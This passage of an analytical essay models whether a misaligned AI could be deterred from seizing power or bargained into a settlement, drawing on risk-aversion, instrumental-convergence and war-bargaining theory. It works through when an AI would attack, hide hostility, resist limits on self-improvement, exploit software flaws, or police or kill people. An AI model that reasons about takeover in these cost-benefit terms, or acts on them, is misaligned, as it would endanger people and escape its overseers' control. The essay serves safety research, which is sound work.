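A higher α means the AI is more risk-averse. If w is in dollars and α is 0.01, then $394 gives the AI 98 percent of its maximum possible utility, so it would prefer a 51 percent chance of $394 to a 50 percent chance of owning the universe.

The next table applies this formula to the example, using illustrative values of γ = 0.99 and p = 0.01 and taking w to be the AI's total discounted reward. It shows the lowest chance of success at which an attack would be worthwhile, ignoring the effort an attack would take.

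| Risk aversion (α) | Chance needed if people may shut it down at any time | Chance needed if compliance guarantees it 50.25 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51% | 51% |
| 0.02 | 66% | 74% |
| 0.05 | 81% | 93% |
| 0.1 | 90% | 99.3% |

Risk aversion makes the AI demand better odds, which makes resistance a stronger deterrent. At a decisiveness of 1, the AI needs about 150 times the defenders' effort to have a 99.3 percent chance of winning. At a decisiveness of 5, it needs only 2.7 times their effort, so its risk aversion protects the defenders much less.

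The middle column is lower than the last because compliance is also risky. The AI might run for a thousand periods or lose everything after the first, and a risk-averse AI dislikes that uncertainty too. Training an AI to avoid risk therefore works best if people also give it a secure position. An insecure position might also change the AI's attitude to risk. *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents Under Resource Constraints* reports that the possibility of having to stop when resources run out can make agents either risk-seeking or risk-averse.

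Too much risk aversion causes a different problem, because the AI may prefer a small, safe theft to riskier honest work. Thornley and MacAskill compare a 51 percent chance of earning $394 honestly with a 99 percent chance of stealing $10. The AI with an α of 0.01 works for the $394. With an α of 0.1, it would steal the $10, because $10 already gives it most of the utility it can get. Such an AI would be very unlikely to gamble on taking over the world, but people would need to watch it for small, safe thefts.

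They also accept that risk aversion wouldn't restrain an AI that was almost certain to win. Even Bostrom's AI that wants only one paperclip takes over when it loses nothing by doing so. A limited goal reduces what an AI can gain from conquest, so even a little resistance can do much to deter it, but some resistance is still necessary.

Developers might not succeed in making an AI risk-averse, but *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) reports that training on a written description of a cautious character made models more risk-averse. The training also made all four tested models more inclined to prefer immediate rewards, which corresponds to a lower γ in the model above. Both changes would make the AI easier to deter, though an AI that cares little about later rewards may be less useful for long projects.

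But nobody can safely train an AI on real opportunities to take over the world. Developers have to train it on small gambles and hope that it stays cautious when the stakes are enormous. According to Forethought, early experiments suggest that risk aversion learned at low stakes carries over substantially but imperfectly to astronomically high ones. An AI that was only pretending to be risk-averse would also pass low-stakes tests. In the forum discussion *Risk averse AIs*, someone defending the proposal is not confident that risk aversion would carry over in a badly misaligned AI, only that the chances are high enough to make the idea worth pursuing.

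### Would an AI seek catastrophic power just because it was useful?

These calculations assume that the AI attacks whenever the sums favor it. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that people who expect this have run three claims together:

- **Goal Realization:** some things, such as power, would help with a wide range of goals.
- **Goal Pursuit:** a wide range of agents would be likely to pursue those things.
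- **Catastrophic Goal Pursuit:** they would be likely to pursue them so far that success would permanently disempower humanity.

Thorstad accepts that money would help with many of his own goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. To show that an AI would take over the world, one has to show both that power would be useful to it and that it cares so little about the consequences that it would be willing to disempower humanity to gain power.

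In Carlsmith's terms, Thorstad expects inhibition to be high. In the example, an AI that disliked attacking by more than 48.75 units would comply even if nobody resisted. Saklakov represents an aligned AI in the same way, by making C enormous. If most AIs are like this, they will behave well however weak the defenses are, so we can learn little about the strength of the defenses from their good behavior.

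Thorstad thinks the usual reply, that AIs may be misaligned, establishes too little. An AI that cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea would be misaligned without being dangerous. The argument works only if the AI gives far too little weight to human disempowerment, or values something else enough to outweigh it. Thorstad accepts that training often produces goals other than the intended ones, but points out that the documented cases mostly involve simple systems, such as a game-playing agent that learned to collect keys and ignored the chests they opened. When he asked the language model GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumors to cure cancer faster, it refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

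The refusal is weak evidence, since a model can give the right answer in conversation and behave differently when it has a long task and real tools. But it does show that an AI can understand the objection to a monstrous plan even if nobody programmed that objection in.

Thorstad also criticizes the theorem by Turner and colleagues on which Saklakov relies. The theorem concerns an agent that moves between possible states of the world. It compares each set of goals with every way of reshuffling the values that the agent assigns to those states, and shows that states leading to more options come out ahead in most of the reshuffled versions. Shutdown leads nowhere else, so most versions avoid it. Thorstad makes three objections:

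- Avoiding shutdown isn't the same as disempowering humanity. An AI might want to stay on in order to save whales.
- Designers could replace the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states in which the AI counts sheep forever. By the theorem's logic, most versions would then choose Dreamland. If that seems absurd, because a sensible agent would see that all those states are much the same, then counting states is a poor way to predict behavior.
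- Reshuffled values may have nothing to do with the values an AI is likely to acquire. Someone who values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100 didn't have an even chance of valuing them the other way round.

The last objection seems the strongest, because training doesn't produce values at random. But it depends on training being good enough to rule out the dangerous values, and Thorstad argues for this mostly by analogy with people and current language models. Carlsmith also uses people as an example in his report on power-seeking, but his comparison is less reassuring. Few people devote their lives to building a billion-dollar company, because the likely return is too low, but most would cross the street to pick up a billion-dollar check. On this view, human restraint depends partly on how hard it is to get power, so an AI might hold back less if it faced less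 resistance.

### How much risk would an AI with unknown goals accept?

In Tarsney's model, a reply to earlier papers by Thorstad and Gallow, agents have randomly drawn goals, and more power means a wider range of possible results to choose from. If one position offers more than another in every direction, almost any such agent will accept a small enough risk to reach it. The model doesn't specify how small, so we can't use it to work out how much resistance would deter an agent.

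The answer depends heavily on what kind of goals the AI has. Tarsney distinguishes agents that are easy to please, which consider most outcomes nearly ideal, from agents that are hard to please, which consider most outcomes nearly worthless. Suppose the world could turn out in ten ways. If the AI complies, each is equally likely. If it attacks and wins, it can choose the outcome, and if it loses, it gets the one it likes least.

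| Agent | Worth of compliance | Chance of success needed | Effort needed, as a multiple of the defenders' (m = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to please: nine outcomes worth 1, one worth 0 | 0.9 | 90% | 9 |
| In between: values spread evenly from 0 to 1 | 0.5 | 50% | 1 |
| Hard to please: one outcome worth 1, nine worth 0 | 0.1 | 10% | 0.11 |

The hard-to-please agent would attack with a lower chance of success than the easy-to-please one would accept. (The table again doesn't count the effort of attacking as a loss.) The same defenses could therefore deter one AI but not another of equal ability, and defenders who don't know the AI's goals can't tell which they are facing.

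Tarsney doesn't claim to have settled how AIs would behave when seeking power has serious downsides. Tarsney thinks the most interesting calculation would be the probability that an AI seeks power when its chance of success is limited and failure would have severe consequences for it. That would require well-founded assumptions about the AI's likely goals and about the downsides and risks of seeking power over humanity. The thresholds in this section show how such a calculation could work, but their inputs are invented.

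The model also leaves open when one agent's power comes at the expense of another's. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza who are all so deferential that any of them could decide the toppings. Each has complete power over the outcome without reducing anyone else's. An AI meets resistance only where its goals conflict with people's goals and they aren't willing to defer to it.

Tarsney notes that even near-absolute power might not tempt an agent if its prospects are already very good or the costs are very high. In a world of many competing powers, the usefulness of power may not help us much in predicting what an AI will do. Thompson suggests that equally strong AIs nearby might restrain even an AI that could evade any government's sanctions. In the example, such rivals would raise D and lower the value of winning, since an AI that defeated humanity would still have to deal with the other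 AIs.

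## Can costly resistance lead to a settlement instead of a fight?

An AI that people can't deter might still prefer a deal to a fight. Fighting uses up resources that the two sides could have divided, so some division should leave both better off than war. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) built a simple model of this idea for states in dispute and asked why rational leaders ever fight. Barnett uses the same reasoning to argue that we should expect AI systems to compromise.

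### What each side will accept

Let everything in dispute be worth 1, and let p be the AI's chance of winning it all in a war. War is then worth p minus its own cost to the AI, and 1 − p minus their own cost to people. Both sides prefer any division in which the AI's share lies between

p − (the AI's cost of war) and p + (people's cost of war)

The settlement range is the set of deals that both sides prefer to fighting, and its width is the sum of their costs of fighting. In Fearon's example, two players can agree on how to split $100, or each can pay $20 for an even chance of winning the whole sum. Fighting is worth $30 to each on average, so any split that gives each player at least $31 is better for both.

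The next table applies the model to an AI that would win a fight with probability 0.8, using invented costs. The last column shows the AI's share if the two sides split evenly what they save by not fighting.

| Case | AI's chance | AI's cost | People's cost | Settlement range for the AI's share | AI's share if savings are split |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.7 to 1.0 | 0.85 |
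| Resistance costs the AI more | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.5 to 1.0 | 0.75 |
| Resistance also lowers its odds | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.3 to 0.8 | 0.55 |
| People protect themselves better | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.7 to 0.85 | 0.78 |

At the starting point, the AI would turn down anything less than 0.7. If resistance raises its cost to 0.3, it will accept 0.5. Resistance can therefore benefit defenders who would probably lose a war, even if the war is never fought.

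How much people gain from raising the AI's cost of fighting depends on who makes the final take-it-or-leave-it offer. If people make it, the higher cost cuts the AI's share from 0.7 to 0.5. If the AI makes it, the AI gets 1.0 at either cost, and people can improve their terms only by reducing its odds of winning or their own losses. Shelters and backup power stations might then help them more than weapons that hurt the AI.

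Fearon measures costs relative to what the winner gains, so Mohseni's point that a given loss matters less to a more capable AI applies here too. An AI with vast ambitions would demand a share of the stakes almost equal to its probability of winning, however fiercely people fought.

The model also assumes that neither side likes gambling and that they can divide what they are fighting over. An AI trained to be risk-averse, as Thornley and MacAskill propose, would settle for less than 0.7. Indivisible goods don't necessarily prevent a settlement. Powell (2006) points out in *War as a Commitment Problem* that two sides could draw lots for such a good, with the same odds that war would give them, and avoid the losses from fighting. The difficulty is getting the loser to accept the result.

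### When both sides expect to win

The simplest reason a bargain might fail is that the two sides disagree about who would win. If both players in the $100 example are sure they would win, each expects to get $80 from fighting, and no split of the $100 can give both that much.

Suppose the AI knows that its chance of winning is 0.8, but people think it is only 0.4. With the original costs, the AI won't take less than 0.7 and people won't concede more than 0.6, so they fight. If resistance raises the AI's cost to 0.3, it will accept 0.5, which people are willing to give. A deal is possible whenever the two estimates differ by less than the two sides' combined costs. Costly resistance therefore makes war less likely and improves people's terms, although people who underestimate the AI might still offer too little.

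Talking doesn't easily remove the disagreement, because a weak party has reason to claim that it is strong. Demonstrating real strength can also destroy it. In 1903 Russia rejected repeated Japanese offers of compromise over Korea and Manchuria because its leaders were almost certain they could defeat Japan. Japan's chief of staff gave Japan a fifty-fifty chance of winning if it attacked immediately. Japan had better intelligence and a good plan, but revealing the plan would have helped Russia counter it. An AI that relied on unknown software flaws would be in much the same position, because defenders could patch any flaw it demonstrated. It would also have to reveal that it was hostile before it could bargain, and people might respond by switching it off.

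Hidden information probably explains the start of a war better than its length, because after a few years of fighting each side usually knows what the other can do. Yet Powell reports that 39 of the 123 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999 lasted at least ten years. Learning more about an enemy can also lead to war. Britain made concessions to Hitler while it was unsure of his aims, and fought once it was convinced that no concession it could tolerate would satisfy him.

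### Promises that the stronger side would break

A commitment problem can cause a war even if both sides know everything. Suppose people would defeat an AI with probability 0.7 today but only 0.2 next year, and the costs are those in the table's first row. War today is worth 0.7 − 0.2 = 0.5 to people. Next year the AI will accept no less than 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7, so the best deal people can get then is 0.3, and they do better to attack now.

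A lasting division that gave people 0.6 and the AI 0.4 would be better for both than this war. But the AI would be able to demand more next year, and nobody could hold it to a promise not to. It could let people have everything until then, but that would prevent the war only if the coming year counted for more than about 29 percent of all that is at stake. In this example, people attack even if they never expect the AI to attack them, because they fear the peace they would have to accept later, as Fearon says of declining states.

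Powell shows that the same mechanism underlies several kinds of war. Bargaining breaks down when power shifts quickly by more than the two sides would save by not fighting. Here the shift is 0.5 and the savings are 0.3. If people could raise the AI's losses from a war next year from 0.1 to 0.3, a later deal could be worth 0.5 to them, and even a small concession in the meantime would remove their reason to attack. Resistance that only works while people are ahead doesn't help with this problem.

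An AI that wanted to avoid a preventive attack might therefore give people a lasting way to punish it, such as a device that would destroy resources it values. This would work only if the AI couldn't disable the device later and people were willing to use it even if doing so hurt them too. Fearon notes that rising states have sometimes given up part of their new strength for the same reason. In classical European diplomacy, a state that gained territory was expected to let its rivals make compensating gains.

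The AI can also be the side losing its advantage. A misaligned AI might expect people to develop safer and equally capable AI systems soon, and so might have to use its lead before it disappeared.

An advantage to striking first creates a similar problem. If the AI would win with probability 0.9 by attacking first but only 0.5 if people attacked first, it would demand at least 0.8, and people would concede at most 0.7. Any agreement would leave at least one side tempted to attack. Fearon doubts that this alone causes many wars, since states have often lived in peace for years with the same weapons. A first-strike advantage is more likely to shrink the settlement range and make other problems harder to solve.

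The two sides may also be bargaining over sources of power. In 1939 Finland refused to give the Soviet Union a few small islands, partly because it feared that Stalin would use them to press for more. If each concession changes the odds of winning a war only slightly, the parties can avoid war by making a long series of them. Abrupt changes are more dangerous. In one version of Powell's model, a concession leads to war if it shifts the odds by more than d/(1 − d), where d is the fraction of resources that war would destroy. If d is 0.2, the threshold is 25 percentage points. Agreeing to a reliable off-switch might shift the odds by more than this, because the AI would lose most of its ability to fight.

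Governments may add a further problem, because leaders can gain from a war that hurts their country. Suppose a deal with an AI would leave a country with 0.5, while war would leave it with 0.4 on average. Suppose also that the governing party cares only about what it controls, and has a 40 percent chance of staying in office after the deal and a 90 percent chance after a victory. It would then value the deal at 0.2 and the war at 0.36.

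### Would bargaining with an AI be harder?

In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein argues that hidden information and commitment problems are especially likely between AI and humanity. The paper concerns AI systems that have roughly human-level power and goals that conflict with ours, whether they act as one system or as a group.

The paper's argument about information starts with the difficulty of estimating the chance of winning a war from a test score. No war between people and AI has taken place, and the weapons might be unfamiliar. People also understand little about how AI systems reach decisions, and the systems may behave differently outside the conditions in which developers tested them. These problems don't make disagreement inevitable, since both sides might be equally uncertain. But Goldstein expects AI systems to analyze evidence differently from people, and expects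 many people to be overconfident because they see AI as a tool that could never be a party to a negotiation.

The argument about power shifts seems stronger. AI systems improve as developers use more data and computing power, some abilities appear suddenly, and AI can speed up the work of improving AI. The Zero Energy results fit this account, since GPT-5.6 Sol never broke into that network and its successor did so every time. A change that abrupt leaves little time to adjust an agreement, although skill at hacking isn't the same as a chance of winning a war.

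Goldstein also worries that a war between people and AI would be hard to limit. Human enemies often stop at a river, spare civilians or avoid nuclear weapons because each expects the other to do the same. Schelling called such obvious limits focal points. These limits depend on both sides having similar things to protect, and an AI might have no civilians or cities. Its computers might be in human cities, so people couldn't attack it without killing other people.

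The paper illustrates the danger with a game in which each side gets 0.4 if both fight a limited war and 0.1 if both fight a total one. If only one side holds back, it gets nothing and the other gets 0.3. Limited war is the best outcome for both, but holding back makes sense for a side only if it thinks the other is more than 50 percent likely to do the same.

Goldstein proposes several remedies:

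- **For hidden information:** better tests of military abilities, research into how AI systems reach decisions, war games, and AI systems that reason more like people.
- **For power shifts:** limits on how fast AI improves, and a ban on AI systems that improve AI systems.
- **For the lack of focal points:** a clear division between civilian and military AI, published lists that match each human city with a computing cluster, and perhaps a territory for AI systems, for example in Antarctica.

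Other proposals aim to make peace more attractive by giving AI systems property and contract rights or a place in democratic institutions. Some of these measures could work against each other. A territory would give AI systems a border to respect, but also the kind of secure base that Karnofsky thinks they would need for a takeover. Limits on self-improvement would slow the power shift, but an AI might resist them for that reason, so they would be easier to introduce before any AI was strong enough to object. Better measurement seems the safest of the proposals, but it wouldn't solve a commitment problem, because people who knew that an AI was about to overtake them would have a clearer reason to attack.

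### Could takeover be cheap and still not worth it?

Barnett accepts that a very capable AI might be able to defeat everyone, but argues that it might not want to, because it has to compare conquest with what it could get through trade and law. As people become weaker, conquering them takes fewer resources, but the AI also gains less, because they own less and pose less of a threat. If an AI lawfully controlled 99 percent of the world's wealth, conquest could add only the last 1 percent, and would be a mistake if it used up more than that, even if victory were certain. Saklakov's threshold depends on the same comparison, but in Barnett's argument the gain shrinks as the AI gets richer.

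Barnett also doubts that a single AI will be in a position to choose between settling and fighting. Wealth, revenue and military power are unevenly distributed, but one party rarely holds more than 80 percent of any of them. AI systems from different projects would have different goals, and they would learn to coordinate gradually, which would give people time to react. If shared grievances did unite them, people could reduce their reasons to revolt by giving them legal rights. Barnett did not claim that compromise was guaranteed, and put the chance of a catastrophic AI takeover in the next 50 years at perhaps 10 percent.

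The weakness in Barnett's argument is that as people's share of the world's wealth shrinks, both the AI's gain from conquest and its cost fall. People with 1 percent of that wealth can't resist much, so conquering them might cost the AI only a tenth of 1 percent. Barnett's conclusion holds if the gain falls faster than the cost, but nothing in the general economics of war shows that it would.

An AI could also have reasons to remove weak people other than taking their property. If they were free to build computers, they might create a rival AI, so the first AI would have to guard against them for as long as the deal lasted. Powell describes how states can go to war for a similar reason, when deterring an enemy forever costs more than trying to eliminate it. In 1953 President Eisenhower wrote that the cost of deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely might drive the United States to war or to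 some form of dictatorship.

Suppose an AI would use 2 units of resources a year to police people, or 100 units once to kill them. If it valued next year's resources 95 percent as much as this year's, it would value the total used for policing at 40 units, so it would keep the deal. If it cared more about the future and valued next year's resources 99 percent as much, the total would be 200 units, so it would kill them.

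Some people reply that policing would take only a tiny part of the solar system's resources, because a superintelligent AI could assign small drones to watch each person and block any attempt to build a rival. In the example, if policing took 0.1 units a year, the more patient AI would put the total at 10 units and keep the deal. Others doubt that any such system would work for billions of years. Nobody has a good estimate of the resources that policing or killing would take, so the objection is serious but doesn't show that killing would take fewer.

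Even if the AI settled, the terms could be terrible for people. Suppose it had a 99.9 percent chance of winning a fight, and fighting would cost it 0.1 percent of what was at stake. It would accept any share above 99.8 percent, which would leave people with at most 0.2 percent. At the population density of Bangladesh, the world's people would need about 4 percent of the Earth's land, so 0.2 percent of the Earth would be far too little. The same share of the solar system would be more than anyone has today, but most of the solar system's resources are out of reach at first. An AI in a hurry to expand might also value the Earth's land and energy most at the start, when people depend on them completely.

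### Three situations with a superintelligent AI

Goldstein excludes AI systems vastly stronger than humanity, comparing them to people who step on anthills. Thompson tries to show that even such an AI could have reason to hold back. The zinc example from the start comes from Thompson's work, but in the later cases there, people can no longer punish theft. The AI gives no weight to people's welfare and wants only what they produce.

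In one case, other AIs of equal strength control neighboring areas. If the local AI takes everything, people move part of their production to a rival that takes less. The AI can avoid this by taking only part of their output. Suppose taking everything earns it 100 in the first period and 20 in each later one, while taking part earns it 60 every time. With a discount factor of δ, it does better to take only part if

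δ × (100 − 20) ≥ 100 − 60

so it holds back if δ is at least 0.5. At 0.9, restraint is worth 600 to it and taking everything only 280.

Thompson next considers an AI with no rivals. People can't leave, but they have little reason to produce zinc if the AI always takes all of it. An AI with a lasting monopoly therefore taxes them and leaves enough to keep them working, under the same condition as before. Mancur Olson used this reasoning to explain why a secure dictator may rob people less than a passing bandit does. The AI might even limit its own power to take zinc if people would then produce enough extra to make up for it. Thompson accepts that such an AI could enslave people, but expects it to provide food, health care and education if these raised output.

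In the last case, the AI has one chance to take zinc and no long-term stake in the people who make it. The producers know it would steal any surplus, so they make only enough for themselves. With no surplus to steal, the AI has to pay in advance to get more zinc. If the zinc is worth 50 to it once delivered and ignoring people is worth 30, it pays as long as it values later rewards at least 60 percent as much as immediate ones.

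| Situation | A patient AI | An impatient AI |
|---|---|---|
| Rivals nearby | Takes part of the output, and people stay | Takes everything once, and people move production to a rival |
| Lasting monopoly | Taxes people and leaves enough to keep them working | Takes everything every time |
| No long-term stake | Pays in advance, and people deliver | Ignores people, who live at subsistence level |

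Thompson concludes that the worst outcome occurs only if people can't punish the AI, they can't leave, and the AI is impatient. Impatience seems unlikely because an AI with backup copies has no natural lifespan, but an AI that expects its developers or a rival to replace it may still be impatient.

The order of the cases is also puzzling. Thompson writes that people fare worse in each successive case, but by the model's payoffs they do best in the last, where a patient AI pays them the full price. When the AI has a monopoly, it taxes them without payment. This is because people in the last case can refuse to produce a surplus, and the AI has no way to force them. A real AI strong enough to take all their zinc could presumably threaten people who refused to work. Germany got a great deal of labor from occupied France without paying for it in advance.

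### Does human work stay valuable?

All three situations depend on the AI wanting what people produce. Thompson defends this assumption using comparative advantage, the principle that two parties can gain from trade even if one is better at everything. The AI might be better than people at making zinc, but its computing power might be more useful for designing spacecraft, so it would leave the zinc to people.

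Comparative advantage shows that human work can have some value, but not that it is worth more than the resources people use. Suppose a person produces zinc worth $20,000 a year. If the land, energy and materials that keep that person alive and working would earn the AI only $5,000 in other uses, the person's work leaves a surplus of $15,000 to tax. If the AI could earn $30,000 by using those resources to run robots, keeping the person would cost it $10,000 a year. Trade between countries seldom raises this problem, because one country can't usually take over another's land and replace its workers with machines.

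The same difficulty appears in the model's formula. Theft is a poor long-term strategy there because it leaves the AI with only 20 in each later period, compared with 60 from taxes. But if the AI could take the mines and run them itself, it might earn 70 in each later period, and taking everything would then be better no matter how patient the AI was.

Patience could even make matters worse by giving the AI a reason to invest in replacing people, although a long horizon is supposed to protect them. Suppose replacing people with robots would cost the AI 500 and raise its income from 60 to 80 a period, starting in the next period. At a δ of 0.95, the extra income is worth 380, so the AI keeps taxing people. At 0.99, the extra income is worth 1,980, so it replaces them.

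Today's conquerors face a different choice because most income in a modern economy comes from people's work, which is hard to seize and easy to destroy. If AI did most of the work, people would live mainly on what they owned, and an attacker could take that property without their cooperation. Thompson's argument is therefore most convincing for a period when AI is very powerful but still needs people to mine, build and repair things.

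Thompson considers an AI that needs nothing from people but harms them as a side effect, such as by polluting the air. Drawing on the economist Ronald Coase, Thompson suggests that people could compensate it for stopping, if the terms were easy enough to define and enforce. But they would have to offer something it wanted and couldn't just take. Otherwise, they could bargain only by threatening to do damage, and the AI would concede no more than it expected to lose by fighting them.
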